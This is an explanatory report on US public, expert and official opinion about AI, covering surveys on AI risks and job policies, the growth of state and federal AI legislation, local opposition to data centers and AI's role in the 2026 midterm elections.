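People's reasons for worrying better indicate which route they took. When Navigator asked respondents to choose their top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. The economy and the effects on society were each chosen by 35%. Most of these harms require an AI that works well. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, which is also consistent with a belief that AI is powerful.

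These answers suggest that the second route is more common, but the pollsters' choice of questions may partly explain that result. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) or about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%), and left out harm from ordinary mistakes. When Pew asked about inaccurate information, two-thirds of the public were very or extremely concerned. Many people have probably taken both routes, since someone can believe that AI invents court cases and that it will take their job.

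Questions about specific policies don't always separate the two groups either. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, and 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. That option would appeal both to people who fear superhuman AI and to people who think the systems are too error-prone to release. Questions about liability and job protection would separate the groups better, because someone who thinks AI can't do anyone's job properly has less reason to want protection from it.

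### What experts and the public want done about jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people about both their expectations and their preferred policies. It found that experts strongly favored targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported those too, but also backed a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. According to the study's newsletter summary on forecastingresearch, the participants included 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

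The experts rejected broader measures even though they expected AI to be far more capable by 2030. In a scenario where AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, they expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

Beliefs about AI's abilities also don't determine what someone expects to happen to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. For example, two economists might agree that rapid AI progress has a 50% chance, but one thinks it would add two percentage points to annual growth and the other thinks half a point. Their average forecasts would then differ by 0.75 points (half of 2 minus half of 0.5).

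Different expectations about jobs could still explain why the public wants broader measures, but other evidence suggests they aren't the whole explanation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected members of county, city and township governments for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Of these officials, 48% expected AI to reduce employment in their community and 17% expected an increase. Yet their preferences looked more like the experts' than the public's. They opposed a universal basic income by 58% to 24%, and 76% favored retraining.

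One possible reason is that officials have to balance budgets. Another is that people who expect the same number of job losses don't face the same risk of losing their own jobs. A tenured economist and a cashier could agree on the 10 million job losses and still differ on whether a retraining course is enough. A fairer test would compare experts with members of the public who made the same forecasts. If the two groups still wanted different policies, their forecasts couldn't be the reason.

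Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more over policy. The Annenberg survey found a similar pattern between the parties.

### From coverage to legislation

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and a surge in coverage followed.

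| Officials who thought | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support rose in both parties, so a change in the mix of Democrats and Republicans can't explain the increase. News coverage might explain it, because about half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which would make them easier for journalists to influence. But lobbyists and colleagues could have influenced them too, and by 2023 officials could also try ChatGPT for themselves. The public had become more worried over the same year, so some officials may have been following their voters. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

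Lawmakers also became more active as coverage grew. Hatz and colleagues cite counts showing that AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, up 440% from about 35 the year before. The timing is consistent with coverage prompting legislation, but ChatGPT could have prompted both, and journalists also write about bills and hearings. Introducing a bill is an easy way to respond to a headline, and only 14 of the 191 state bills became law that year.

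By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Some states have already passed laws. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

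These laws only partly match what the public says it wants. In the spring Annenberg survey, 52% thought the federal government should lead AI regulation and 15% thought the states should, with the rest unsure. The Illinois audits come closer to public preferences, because independent experts were the most popular choice (48%, compared with 21% for AI companies) when Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate AI.

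Broad support has not been enough to produce a federal law of this kind. It may have helped the state laws pass, but a law can match public opinion without being a response to it, since legislators also hear from researchers, companies and campaigners, and read about incidents themselves. Crediting public opinion would require evidence that legislators would have acted differently if voters had been indifferent.

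The public is more likely to have influenced policy on data centers, because people protested at particular sites instead of only answering polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* mentions protests in dozens of states and reports that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. Public opposition may have led to the pauses, but the pauses may also have persuaded some people that data centers were a problem.

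The 2026 midterms gave politicians their first real chance to see whether AI could lose them votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, lost. Public First, one of the groups spending on AI policy, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

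The results don't fully support that conclusion, because it was a bad year for Republicans and many would have lost whoever had backed them. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that Public First and its rival Leading the Future had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that largely avoided AI, so voters who saw them learned little about where the candidates stood on it. Some candidates did campaign on AI, including Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan and called for a new federal agency to regulate it. But he tied the issue to jobs and affordability, so even those votes don't measure how much people cared about AI itself.
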